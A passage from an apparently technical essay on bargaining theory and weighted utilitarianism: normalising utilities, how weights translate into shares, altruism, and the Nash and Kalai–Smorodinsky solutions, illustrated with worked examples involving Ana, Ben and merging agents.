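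However, a worst outcome can affect the weights even if nobody would choose it. Suppose the feasible set also includes a disaster in which Ana loses her house, with a utility of −1 for her and 0 for Ben. Her utilities now range from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, so her weight falls to half of Ben's. On the quarter circle, the weights are proportional to the two utilities, so √x must be half of √(1−x), and Ana's share drops from 0.5 to 0.2. The axioms permit this because the disaster isn't redundant. Dhillon and Mertens open with a quotation arguing that comparisons of strength of preference must draw on alternatives outside the pair being compared.

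Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, avoids this problem by measuring from the disagreement point. An agent's normalised gain is

(b − q)/(M − q),

where b is the agent's utility from the agreement, q is its disagreement utility, and M is the most it could get from a deal that leaves nobody worse off than disagreement. The disaster affects neither q nor M. In support of this scale, Pivato imagines an arbitrator who is indifferent between always giving the entire surplus to Ana and always giving it to Ben. If the arbitrator also treats lotteries as an expected-utility maximiser would, every lottery between these two extremes is equally good. On the normalised graph, these lotteries form the straight line where the two gains sum to one. The arbitrator prefers points beyond this line because they improve on some lottery on it for both agents,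 and a higher sum is always better. The argument is only as strong as the initial indifference, though. An arbitrator who knew that the surplus would save Ana's life and buy Ben a bicycle would have no reason to be indifferent.

### Equal variances

Range normalisation uses only two points on each agent's scale. Variance normalisation uses all of them:

(u − μ)/σ,

where μ is the agent's average utility over the possible outcomes and σ is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far the utilities spread around that average. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for this method in 2013, and later did so again with William MacAskill and Toby Ord, on the ground that it gives everyone an equal say. They were also interested in how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is true, with the theories taking the place of the agents.

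When two agents' utilities have equal variance, adding them gives the agents an equal say in a geometric sense, because the sum is exactly as correlated with one agent's utility as with the other's. If the outcomes are equally probable, Ana's utilities can be written as a vector with one entry per outcome and the average subtracted from each entry, and Ben's can be written the same way. The length of each vector is proportional to its standard deviation, so equal variances mean equal lengths, and the sum of two vectors of equal length bisects the angle between them. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors is their correlation, so the sum is equally correlated with both. With three or more agents, these correlations can differ.

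Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara share a house and want to turn a spare room into a study, a workshop or a gym. (The example needs three people because, with two agents and three equally probable outcomes, the two normalisations never lead to different choices unless one of them gives a tie.) Their utilities on the 0–1 scale are as follows.

| | Study | Workshop | Gym | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
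| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.471 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.408 |
| Clara | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Sum, equal ranges | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.50 | |
| Sum, equal variances | 4.35 | 4.45 | 1.22 | |

With equal ranges, they build the study. With equal variances, they build the workshop. To equalize the variances, we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which multiplies Ana's by 2.12, Ben's by 2.45 and Clara's by 2.22. We can ignore the averages because they shift every total equally. Ben gains weight because he places the gym halfway between his best and worst outcomes, which reduces his variance. On the 0–1 scale, Ana prefers the study to the workshop as strongly as Ben prefers the workshop to the study, but her variance is larger because she dislikes the gym as much as the workshop. It is hard to see why their feelings about the gym, which nobody proposes to build, should decide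 which of the other two gets built.

The result also depends on how we count the outcomes. Suppose the workshop could have its bench on the left or on the right, and nobody minds which. If we count these as two of four equally probable outcomes, the multipliers become 2.31, 2.41 and 2.46. The study scores 4.77 and either workshop scores 4.63, so the group now builds the study. If the gym has two versions instead, the group still builds the workshop. Independence of redundant alternatives rules out this dependence, and range normalisation does not have it.

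We could fix the example by splitting the workshop's probability between its two versions. But the group would need a rule for deciding which outcomes are versions of the same thing, or some other source of probabilities that all its members accept. The variance also doesn't depend on the disagreement point, so an agent may end up worse off than it would be without a deal.

### Equal just noticeable differences

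A third approach takes its unit from the limits of perception. Psychologists have long measured the just noticeable difference, which is the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can detect in, say, three trials out of four. In 1834, Ernst Weber proposed that it is proportional to the size of the stimulus, so someone who can barely tell 100 grams from 105 can barely tell 200 from 210. Preferences have thresholds too. Duncan Luce observed that a coffee drinker may be indifferent between no sugar and one grain in a cup, and between one grain and two, but not between no sugar and a spoonful.

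Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, use these thresholds to compare people. If Ana prefers one option to another only when its utility is higher by more than δ, then δ is her just noticeable difference in units of utility. The group maximises

u₁/δ₁ + u₂/δ₂,

so each noticeable step counts equally, whoever takes it. If Ana multiplies her utility numbers by ten, δ₁ rises tenfold as well and nothing changes. The idea comes from the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable."

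Argenziano and Gilboa support it with a condition they call consistency. If two allocations differ only in what Ana receives, the group prefers one of them exactly when she does. The group is therefore exactly as sensitive to Ana's share as she is. If units are chosen so that the group's own threshold is 1, raising Ana's utility by δ₁ must raise the group's by 1, and raising Ben's by δ₂ must do the same, which gives weights of 1/δ₁ and 1/δ₂. The formula is exact only for allocations that are a whole number of noticeable steps apart for each person, because preferences reveal little about utility within a step.

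Suppose Ana and Ben follow Weber's law, so that we can use log x and log(1−x) as their utilities, where x is Ana's share of the good. If the smallest change Ana notices is 5 per cent and the smallest Ben notices is 10 per cent, their thresholds are log 1.05 and log 1.10. The sum of their utilities, each divided by its threshold, is highest when Ana gets about 0.66 of the good.

Whether Ana should benefit from her finer perception depends on why she has it. In an example from Argenziano and Gilboa that favours the method, two colleagues want the only parking space beside their office, and one of them uses a wheelchair. Parking a couple of steps further away would make a noticeable difference to him but not to his colleague, so the method gives him the space. In their unfavourable example, two people, one of them a connoisseur, divide an exquisite bottle of wine and an ordinary one. The connoisseur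 notices many more differences between the bottles, so she gets the better one. But she probably acquired her palate by drinking good wine, and the method rewards her for that earlier luck. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that a model with several periods might favour the other drinker, who could learn to appreciate the wine, but they don't construct one.

Consistency is also a stronger assumption than it looks. A group with a good set of scales could detect that Ana had lost a gram of gold even if she could not, and it might reasonably object to the loss. Combining this approach with Harsanyi's theorem raises another difficulty, because the thresholds come from choices without risk, and the resulting utility function need not be the one that describes Ana's choices among lotteries.

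### A scale built from the alternatives

If both agents value money in proportion to its amount, money can serve as a common scale. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, look for a scale that two agents can use without money. Their example is the Roman consuls Caesar and Bibulus, who must choose a policy x between 0 and 1. Caesar wants x to be low and Bibulus wants it to be high. Suppose we start with the utilities 1 − x for Caesar and √x for Bibulus. Lowering x from 0.2 to 0 then raises Caesar's utility from 0.8 to 1 but lowers Bibulus's from about 0.45 to 0, even though both scales run from 0 to 1.

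Echenique and Núñez instead measure a policy's value to an agent by the share of all policies that the agent considers no better. Caesar prefers lower values of x and Bibulus prefers higher ones, so a policy x has a value of 1 − x for Caesar and x for Bibulus, and every gain for one is an equal loss for the other. The scale uses only the order of each agent's preferences, not their strength, so Ana's share x would have a value of x to her whatever her curvature γ.

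The two scales are comparable because they use the same probability measure over policies. Echenique and Núñez give, and prove correct, a test for whether a pair of scales could have come from a common measure. Any set of levels on one agent's scale must correspond to a set on the other's with at least the same total length. The original utilities fail this test because Caesar's levels from 0 to 0.2 correspond to Bibulus's levels from 0.89 to 1, a length of only 0.11.

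Equal weights can't settle the consuls' dispute even on the common scale, because 1 − x and x sum to one for every policy. Echenique and Núñez therefore choose x = 1/2, the policy that maximises the smaller of the two values. They also describe a procedure, the multimatum, that leads the consuls to this policy without anyone else having to know their preferences. Caesar proposes a set of policies. Bibulus either picks one of them or replies with a set that is at least as large, from which Caesar must pick.

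Suppose Caesar proposes all policies from 0 to m. Bibulus can accept and choose m, or he can reply with the policies from 1 − m to 1, from which Caesar will choose 1 − m. Bibulus gets the larger of m and 1 − m, so Caesar does best by setting m = 1/2.

The outcome still depends on how the consuls measure a set of policies. Suppose they are choosing the size of a square garden with sides of up to 100 metres. If they count all lengths equally, the compromise has sides of 50 metres. If they count all areas equally, it covers half the maximum area and has sides of about 71 metres. Echenique and Núñez allow almost any measure, so Caesar would argue for lengths and Bibulus for areas.

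## How much influence a weight gives

Once Ana and Ben have fixed the units of their utility functions, raising Ana's weight never makes her worse off. Depending on the shape of the Pareto frontier, she may gain nothing or the entire good.

### A larger weight never hurts its holder

Suppose a group maximises w·u₁ + R, where u₁ is Ana's utility, w is her weight and R is the weighted sum of everyone else's utilities. The group chooses outcome A. Then Ana's weight rises to v while the other weights stay the same, and the group chooses outcome B. Since A was best under the old weight and B is best under the new one,

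w·u₁(A) + R(A) ≥ w·u₁(B) + R(B),

v·u₁(B) + R(B) ≥ v·u₁(A) + R(A).

If we add these inequalities, the R terms cancel and the rest rearranges to

(v − w)·(u₁(B) − u₁(A)) ≥ 0.

Because v is larger than w, Ana's utility must be at least as high from B as from A. The argument works for any feasible set, with or without lotteries, and however the group breaks ties.

The first inequality also shows that R falls by at least w times Ana's gain. If Ben is the only other agent, he bears this loss, but in a larger group some of the others may gain. For example, when Ana, Ben and Clara decide what to do with their spare room, the study is worth 1 to Ana, 0 to Ben and 1 to Clara on the 0–1 scale, and the workshop is worth 0, 1 and 0.9. If Ana has a weight of 0.8 and the others have weights of 1, they build the workshop, because its total is 1.9 and the study's is 1.8. Raising Ana's weight to 1 gives the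 study a total of 2, so they build the study instead, and Clara gains 0.1. If Clara had slightly preferred the workshop, a large enough rise in Ana's weight would have hurt her as well as Ben.

With three or more agents, raising one agent's weight can leave her worse off if the other weights also change. Suppose the weights sum to one, and Ana has 0.30, Ben 0.20 and Clara 0.50. The study scores 0.80 and the workshop 0.65, so Ana gets her study. If the weights change to 0.35 for Ana, 0.65 for Ben and 0 for Clara, the workshop scores 0.65 and the study 0.35. Ana loses the study even though her weight has risen, because Clara, who also preferred it, now has no weight.

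The feasible set must stay the same too. If Ana's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6 but half the good spoils, she ends up with less. Economists who study households often face this problem, because a change in prices or wages can alter both what a couple can afford and who has more say in spending it. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, separate the two effects. They first hold the weight constant and find the couple's best point on the new frontier. Then they let the weight change, which moves the couple along that frontier.

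Browning and colleagues interpret a spouse's weight as a measure of power. They admit that power is hard to define, but they expect a more powerful person to get more out of a bargain, as a spouse with a larger weight does. If one spouse's weight is zero, the other is a dictator. This reasoning supports using weights to tell whether a spouse's power has risen or fallen, but not to claim that twice the weight means twice the power, because the same ratio of weights can lead to very different divisions.

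### From weights to shares

Ana and Ben's weighted sum is highest when moving a little more of the good from one to the other no longer raises it. At that point, Ana's marginal utility times her weight equals Ben's marginal utility times his:

w·x^(−γ) = (1 − w)·(1 − x)^(−γ).

Rearranging gives the ratio of their shares:

x/(1 − x) = (w/(1 − w))^(1/γ).

The ratio of shares is the ratio of weights raised to the power 1/γ. When the curvature γ is 1, the two ratios are equal. When γ is above 1, the shares are more equal than the weights, and when it is below 1, they are less equal.

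| Ana's weight | Her share at γ = 4 | γ = 2 | γ = 1 | γ = 1/2 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 53% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 0.75 | 57% | 63% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 75% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If marginal utility falls quickly, an agent with a small share values a little more of the good so highly that it gets a substantial amount even with a low weight. If marginal utility hardly falls, the group has little reason to stop giving the good to the agent with the larger weight. Two AI systems that merged with weights of 60 to 40, as in a values handshake, would therefore divide their resources 60 to 40 only if their utilities were logarithmic.

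The ratios of the weights, utilities and shares can also all differ. When γ = 1/2 and the weights are 3 to 1, the utilities √x and √(1−x) are also 3 to 1, but the shares are 9 to 1. When γ = 2, the same weights give shares of about 1.7 to 1.

Chavas, Menon and colleagues (2018), in *Collective household welfare and intra-household inequality*, derive a more general relation for households whose members consume private goods. A member's share of the household's income equals their weight multiplied by a factor. This factor is the utility the member would gain from a small percentage rise in their own income, divided by the increase in the household's weighted sum from the same percentage rise in total income. At γ = 1/2 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the factor is 1.2 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben, which gives the shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in the table. With logarithmic utility, 1 per cent more income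 adds the same amount of utility at every level of income, so the factor is 1 for everyone and each member's share equals their weight.

This equality fails if people have fixed needs. Suppose Ana needs 0.3 of the good to survive and Ben needs 0.1, and each one's utility is the logarithm of whatever they receive beyond that. Chavas and colleagues show that the weights then divide only what is left after these needs are met. With a weight of 0.25, Ana gets her 0.3 plus a quarter of the remaining 0.6, or 0.45 in total. Even with a weight close to zero, she would get slightly more than 0.3.

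If the agents' utility functions differ in curvature, the share that a weight gives an agent depends on how much there is to divide. Suppose γ is 2 for Ana and 1/2 for Ben, and their weights are equal. Ana then gets 72 per cent of one unit of the good, but only 3 per cent of a hundred units. Her marginal utility is very high while she has little and then falls fast, so most of any large surplus goes to Ben. An agreement on equal weights could therefore seem to favour Ana in a poor year and Ben in a rich one.

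### Corners and straight lines

The shape of the frontier explains these differences. Let r be the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's, and let F(u₁) be the most utility Ben can have when Ana has u₁. Where the frontier is smooth and Ana's weight is neither 0 nor 1, the group chooses the point at which the slope F′(u₁) equals −r. If r rises slightly, Ana's utility rises at the rate

du₁/dr = −1/F″(u₁).

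The second derivative F″ measures how sharply the frontier bends. The straighter the frontier, the further the group has to move along it to reach a point with the new slope.

At a corner, such as the sale of the piano at a good price, a change in weight may have no effect. If the possible outcomes are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.8) and (0, 1), the group chooses the compromise (0.8, 0.8) for every w between 0.2 and 0.8. Ana would gain nothing if her weight rose from 0.25 to 0.75, but if it fell from 0.21 to 0.19, her utility would drop from 0.8 to 0.

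Lotteries add the points on the straight edges between these outcomes, but they hardly change the effect of the weights. A lottery with equal chances of (0.8, 0.8) and (0, 1) gives expected utilities of (0.4, 0.9), which is efficient. It maximises the weighted sum only at w = 0.2, where every other point on that edge also maximises it.

A substantial weight can also bring an agent nothing. Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara value money in proportion to its amount, and can divide a prize equally between any two of them or among all three. A sponsor adds 5 per cent to the prize if all three share it, so each then gets 0.35 of the original prize instead of a third. If Clara's weight is c and the others have (1 − c)/2 each, the weighted sum is (1 − c)/2 when she is excluded and 0.35 when she is included. She therefore gets nothing until c exceeds 0.3, even though a weight of 0.29 is almost a third of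 the total. Raising her weight from 0.29 to 0.31 takes her from no money to an equal share.

At γ = 0, Ana and Ben's frontier is a straight line, as in the example of the piano that nobody will buy. Ana therefore gets everything if her weight is 0.51 and nothing if it is 0.49. At exactly 0.5, every division gives the same weighted sum.

Browning and colleagues usually avoid straight segments by choosing strictly concave utility functions, whose marginal utility always falls. They can do this because they mostly study choices without risk, where any increasing transformation of a utility function represents the same preferences. If Ana and Ben only divided known quantities, we could likewise replace their linear utilities with square roots, and each weight would then give a single division.

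The replacement causes trouble when the agents face risk. Suppose Ana and Ben, both at γ = 0, are about to receive half the good each, and someone offers them an even chance that the whole amount will triple or disappear. Both want to accept, because each one's expected amount rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But a group that maximises the sum of the square roots refuses, because the sum is √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.41 without the gamble and its expected value is ½(√1.5 + √1.5) = 1.22 with it. The group can therefore avoid the straight frontier only by refusing some gambles that all its members want.

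A straight frontier also gives agents odd incentives if their weights depend on something they can change. Suppose two agents with linear utilities merge, and their weights are proportional to the resources they bring. Ana brings 51 units and Ben 49, so the merged agent will spend all 100 on Ana. If someone offered Ana 1 more unit and Ben 4 more before the merger, she would have to refuse, because Ben would then bring 53 units to her 52 and the merged agent would spend everything on him.

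### Two agents and a cake

In 2025, the AI researcher Richard Ngo used a straight frontier to argue against treating a group as a maximiser of a weighted sum. In his example, Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and they want to form a single agent whose utility function is a weighted average of theirs. If the agent weights one of them more heavily, it gives that person all the cake, which the other would refuse. If it weights them equally, it is indifferent between all divisions, and Ngo objects that it would then take all of Alice's cake and give it to Bob for the slightest reward. He concludes that agents who join forces need a decision procedure that protects each one's interests, such as letting one cut the cake and the other choose. He also doubts that a weighted sum leaves room for valuing fairness.

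Alice and Bob could draw their weights by lottery, which people had suggested for merging AI systems years before Ngo's example. They bargain over a probability p instead of a weight. With probability p they build an agent that puts all its weight on Alice, and otherwise one that puts all its weight on Bob. Their expected utilities are p and 1 − p, so they can reach any point on the straight frontier by choosing p. For agents with linear utility, this is as good as cutting the cake. But as with the paperclip and staple agents, Alice and Bob must hold the draw themselves before they build anything, and the loser must honour the result.

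On a curved frontier, choosing the weights at random lowers both agents' expected utility. With γ = 1/2, if Ana's weight is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75, her utility is either 0.32 or 0.95, an average of 0.63. A fixed weight of 0.5 gives her 0.71. Ben's expected utility is the same as Ana's in both cases. Agents should therefore randomise only between points on the same straight segment of the frontier.

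Another reply to Ngo is that circumstances may do the work of the lottery. It may be cheaper to make cake for Alice in some situations and for Bob in others. An agent with equal weights then gives the cake to whichever of them is cheaper to supply, and before they know the costs, both may expect to gain from this. Suppose a day's work makes t cakes if the baker works for Alice and 1 − t if the baker works for Bob, and t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If Alice's weight is w, the agent works for her when

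w·t > (1 − w)(1 − t),

which simplifies to t > 1 − w. The probability of this is w, so her chance of getting the day's cake equals her weight. With equal weights, each expects 0.375 cakes a day. If the baker always spent half the day on each of them, they would expect only 0.25. A weight of 0.6 raises Alice's expectation to 0.42 and lowers Bob's to 0.32, a moderate change, although both still value cake linearly. Their frontier has become curved because they are choosing a policy for many possible costs and not a division of one cake.

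This works only if they set the weights in advance and have a good idea of what values of t to expect. If t always lies between 0.5 and 1, equal weights give Alice all the cake every day. Had they known this, they could have given each of them an even chance by setting Alice's weight to 0.25. Ngo granted most of the reply but thought that the approach fails when the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Real agents can't list every situation in advance, and mistakes about a nearly straight frontier cause large losses.

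Alice and Bob could also have the agent break ties in a fixed order. For example, it could maximise the sum of their utilities and, among outcomes with the same total, choose the best one for Alice. On a straight frontier this again gives her the whole cake. It is more useful on a frontier that is partly curved and partly straight, because it picks out the end of the straight segment, which no weights select uniquely if the two parts join smoothly. Points inside the segment still require a lottery. A fixed order also doesn't protect against Ngo's bribe, because if giving the cake to Bob raises the total even slightly, there is no tie to break.

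The simplest reply is that real frontiers curve, because few agents value the hundredth cake as much as the first. Weights of one half would then lead to an ordinary division, and a small bribe would shift it only slightly. This is convincing if the curvature is substantial. But if it is slight, as at γ = 0.1, raising Ana's weight from 0.5 to 0.55 raises her share from 50 to 88 per cent. Two such agents would not face Ngo's three options, but they would still have good reason to fight over a few hundredths of a weight. How far the reply goes depends on what the agents want. A person who wants cake for dinner soon has enough, but an agent that wants as much cake as possible in the universe may never have enough.

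### When the agents care about each other

Up to now, Ana and Ben have each cared only about their own share. Suppose that Ana also cares about Ben. Let a and b be their personal utilities, which depend only on what each of them receives. Ana's utility is now a + 0.5b, so she values Ben's personal utility at half her own, while Ben's utility is still b. With equal weights, the group maximises

(a + 0.5b) + b = a + 1.5b.

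Ana's and Ben's effective weights on their personal utilities, scaled to sum to one, are 0.4 and 0.6. At γ = 1/2, the ratio of shares is the square of the ratio of weights, so Ana gets 31 per cent of the good instead of half.

Her concern for Ben doesn't fully compensate her. Her utility, including what she gets from Ben's welfare, is 0.97 at this division and would be 1.06 at the equal split. If she could choose alone, she would keep 80 per cent and have a utility of 1.12.

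The figure of 0.4 depends on how we scale Ana's new utility function. If we write it as a weighted average, (2/3)a + (1/3)b, equal weights on the two agents give effective weights of 1/3 and 2/3. If we instead scale each agent's utility to run from 0 to 1, the effective weights are about 0.38 and 0.62. None of these scalings restores Ana's effective weight to one half.

*A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications*, an online essay, extends the model to any number of people by making each person's utility a weighted sum of everyone's personal utilities. The effective weight on Clara's personal utility is each agent's weight multiplied by how much that agent cares about Clara, summed over all agents. Clara need not be one of the agents. A child with no say in a family's decisions still has an effective weight if the parents care about the child.

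In the essay's main example, two parents consider buying their child an expensive toy. The child's personal utility would rise by 10, and each parent's would fall by 9 because of the cost. Each parent values the child's personal utility as much as their own and ignores the other parent's, while the child is selfish. Each parent gains 10 − 9 = 1 and the child gains 10, so all three want the toy. Yet the total of their personal utilities falls by 8. If the three have equal weights in the family's decision, the effective weights on their personal utilities are 1 for each parent and 3 for the child, because the child's personal utility counts once for the child and once for each parent.

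People disagree about whether these extra counts are a mistake. They seem unfair to altruists. Ana gets less of the good than Ben because she cares about him and he doesn't care about her. Adding up only personal utilities would return them to an equal split, but it would also forbid the parents to buy the toy, even though everyone in the family wants them to. The argument for the extra counts is that concern for others is part of what people want, and that Ana does get something from Ben's larger share. Groups that require efficiency by their members' own standards can't always ignore that concern.

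Mutual concern reduces the influence of weights. If Ben also values Ana's personal utility at half his own, the effective weight on Ana's personal utility is

(w + 0.5(1 − w))/1.5 = (1 + w)/3.

At γ = 1/2, this rises only from 1/3 to 2/3 as w goes from 0 to 1. A weight of 0.75 gives Ana 66 per cent of the good instead of 90. Even a weight of 1 gives her only 80 per cent, since she would choose to leave Ben the rest. Divisions that give either of them more than 80 per cent are no longer efficient, because both would prefer a more equal one. As Browning and colleagues put it, love removes the extreme points of the frontier. If Ana and Ben each valued the other's personal utility as much as their own, their preferences would be identical and the weights would have no effect.

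Ana might care about Ben's total utility and not just his personal utility. If Ben cares about hers in the same way, each utility function refers to the other:

U_A = a + d·U_B and U_B = b + e·U_A,

where d and e measure how much Ana and Ben care. Solving the two equations gives

U_A = (a + d·b)/(1 − d·e),

and similarly for Ben. As long as d·e is below 1, Ana still ranks outcomes by a + d·b, so the change affects only the scale of her utility. Above 1, the denominator is negative. If each valued the other's total utility at twice their own personal utility, Ana's utility would be −(a + 2b)/3, and she would want both of them to be worse off. Browning and colleagues treat such results as a sign that the equations no longer make sense at that level of concern.

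Economists who infer weights from how couples divide their spending often assume that neither spouse would pay anything for the other's consumption or leisure. Cosaert and Lu criticise this assumption because it overlooks how one spouse's consumption can benefit the other. It can also distort estimates of power. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal weights, but Ana gets only 31 per cent of the good because she is fond of Ben. An economist who assumed that she was selfish would infer that her weight was 0.4 and that Ben had more power.

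## Bargaining solutions and the weights they imply

Ana and Ben can agree on an outcome without first agreeing on weights. A bargaining solution is a rule for choosing one point from a feasible set, given a disagreement point. If the chosen point is on the Pareto frontier, we can then find its implied weights from the supporting line at that point.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, writes that Nash wanted such a rule to predict what rational negotiators would agree on, while an arbitrator might use it to recommend an agreement. For either purpose, theorists usually defend a rule by listing a set of conditions, called axioms, that no other rule satisfies.

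### Four solutions

An agent's gain is its utility from an agreement minus its disagreement utility. Let g₁ be Ana's gain and g₂ Ben's. Nash's solution is the point with the largest product g₁·g₂ among those that leave neither agent worse off than disagreement. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. The outcome must be efficient. If swapping Ana and Ben leaves the problem unchanged, they must get equal utilities (symmetry). Changing the zero or unit of either utility function must not change what the agents do (scale invariance). If some options disappear but the chosen outcome remains feasible, the choice must stay the same (contraction independence, or independence of irrelevant alternatives).

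The proof uses each axiom in turn. By scale invariance, we can choose units in which both disagreement utilities are 0 and both gains at Nash's point are 1. No feasible point can then lie above the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Suppose one did, with utilities a and b. The agents could hold a lottery that yields this point with a small probability t and Nash's point otherwise, and the product of their gains would be

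(1 + t(a − 1))(1 + t(b − 1)) = 1 + t(a + b − 2) + t²(a − 1)(b − 1).

The middle term is positive and, when t is small enough, larger in magnitude than the last. The product would therefore exceed 1, which contradicts the fact that Nash's point has the largest product. Now we enlarge the feasible set to include everything on or below the line, down to some low utility that is the same for both agents. The enlarged problem is symmetric, so any rule that satisfies the axioms must choose (1, 1). When we remove the added points, contraction independence keeps the choice at (1, 1).

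Without symmetry, the other axioms allow the agents to differ in bargaining power. The asymmetric Nash solution maximises

g₁^α · g₂^(1−α),

where α, between 0 and 1, is Ana's bargaining power. This exponent behaves quite differently from a weight in the joint objective. Suppose both disagreement utilities are zero and both agents have the same curvature γ, below 1. Their utilities are proportional to x^(1−γ) and (1−x)^(1−γ), so the solution maximises

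(x^α · (1 − x)^(1−α))^(1−γ),

which is largest at x = α. A bargaining power of 0.6 gives Ana 60 per cent of the good whatever the curvature, whereas the share that a weight of 0.6 gives her varies with it. Qin, Tan and Wong (2023), in *On Iterated Nash Bargaining Solutions*, show how to recover bargaining powers from agreements in simple problems. In the simplest one, the agents divide a fixed total of utility, and each agent's share of the total equals its bargaining power.

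Contraction independence is the most disputed of Nash's axioms. Suppose Ana and Ben can reach the utility pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), as well as lotteries over them, and get zero if they disagree. Nash's solution is (0.75, 0.75). Then a new option appears that gives Ana 1 and Ben 0.7. For any utility Ana gets, the most Ben can get is now at least as high as before. Yet Nash's solution moves to the new option, because the product of their utilities is 0.7 there and was 0.56 at the old solution, and Ben loses 0.05.

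Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 to replace contraction independence with individual monotonicity, which prevents this. It requires that if the feasible set grows while the most Ana could get stays the same, Ben does not lose. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain, counting only agreements that leave nobody worse off than disagreement. In the example, the largest gains are both 1, so the agents get equal utilities, 0.75 each before the new option appears and about 0.77 each afterwards.

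Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, connects the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. Contraction independence requires the chosen agreement to stay the same when other options are removed, even if their removal shifts the balance of power. Nakamura objects to this, and so keeps the condition only for problems in which all agents have the same maximum utility. The resulting rules still maximise a product of utilities, each divided by its maximum and raised to an exponent, but the exponents can depend on the agreement being evaluated. If the exponents are always equal, the rule is the Nash solution. If each agreement is instead evaluated with the exponents that make its product smallest, only the agent with the smallest fraction of its maximum utility has a nonzero exponent, and the rule is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

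The egalitarian solution gives both agents the same gain and makes it as large as possible. Enlarging the feasible set never hurts either agent, which is a stronger condition than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies. But the egalitarian solution isn't scale invariant. Kıbrıs illustrates this with the European Union and a country that wants to join it, which negotiate over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union's utility is 1 − t, the country's is t, and both get zero if they disagree. All the symmetric rules above set the tariff at 1/2. If we double the Union's utility to 2(1 − t), the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky tariffs stay at 1/2, but the egalitarian tariff rises to 2/3, where both gains are 2/3.

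Kalai (1977) proves in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* that bargainers whose agreements satisfy certain plausible axioms must be comparing their utilities with each other. The egalitarian solution is one of the rules that satisfy his axioms, so agents can use it only if they already have a common scale for their utilities.

### The weights behind Nash's solution

The proof of Nash's theorem also gives the implied weights. When both gains at Nash's point are 1, the supporting line is u₁ + u₂ = 2. In the agents' original units, this means that every feasible point satisfies

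(u₁ − d₁)/g₁ + (u₂ − d₂)/g₂ ≤ 2,

where d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement utilities and g₁ and g₂ are the gains at Nash's point. The left-hand side equals 2 at Nash's point itself, so this point maximises u₁/g₁ + u₂/g₂. Nash's implied weights are therefore inversely proportional to the agents' gains. In the asymmetric solution, they are proportional to α/g₁ and (1 − α)/g₂. If the frontier has a corner at the chosen point, other weights support it too, but these always do.

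At Nash's solution, multiplying each agent's weight by its gain gives the same number k for both. Matveenko shows in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation of the Nash Bargaining* that the converse also holds. If an outcome maximises the weighted sum for some weights, and the weighted gains are equal under those same weights, the outcome is Nash's solution. This is because no other agreement can have weighted gains that add up to more than 2k, and two positive numbers with a sum of at most 2k have a product of at most k².

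The agent who gains less has the larger weight, partly because of the choice of units. When the Union doubles its utility numbers, its gain doubles and its implied weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the tariff stays the same. Even in fixed units, a larger implied weight need not mean a better deal if the feasible set has changed. When the new option raises Ana's utility from 0.75 to 1, her implied weight falls from 0.5 to 0.41.

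### When Ana has an alternative

Ana and Ben's quarter circle is symmetric, so if both get nothing without an agreement, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give each of them half the good and imply equal weights. Now suppose that Ana can secure a utility of 0.6 on her own, which is what 36 per cent of the good would give her, while Ben still gets nothing. Ana can then gain at most 0.4 from an agreement, and Ben can gain at most 0.8, his utility when Ana gets exactly 0.6.

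To find Nash's solution, recall that the implied weights on the arc are proportional to the utilities. They must also be inversely proportional to the gains, so

u₁/u₂ = u₂/(u₁ − 0.6).

Since u₂² = 1 − u₁², this becomes 2u₁² − 0.6u₁ − 1 = 0, which gives u₁ = 0.873 and a share of 0.76. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Ben's gain must be twice Ana's, because 0.8 is twice 0.4. The egalitarian solution requires u₂ = u₁ − 0.6. A fourth rule, Pivato's relative utilitarian solution, maximises the sum of the gains after dividing each by its largest possible value,

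(u₁ − 0.6)/0.4 + u₂/0.8,

so Ana's weight is twice Ben's and her share is four times his.

| Solution | Ana's share | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Ana's implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 76% | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 74% | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Egalitarian | 88% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Relative utilitarian | 80% | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The egalitarian solution is the best of the four for Ana because her utility rises slowly at this end of the arc. She needs a large share of the good to gain as much as Ben gains from a small one.

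Ana's weights rise from one half to between 0.62 and 0.73, although neither the agents' preferences nor the frontier has changed. A group with fixed weights can't respond in this way, because the point that maximises a weighted sum doesn't depend on the disagreement point. With equal weights, Ana would still get half the good and a utility of 0.71. She would accept this if her alternative were worth 0.6. If it were worth 0.8, she would refuse, even though both agents would be better off giving her 80 per cent of the good than failing to agree. If the group permanently raised her weight to 0.64, she would get 76 per cent even when she had no alternative.

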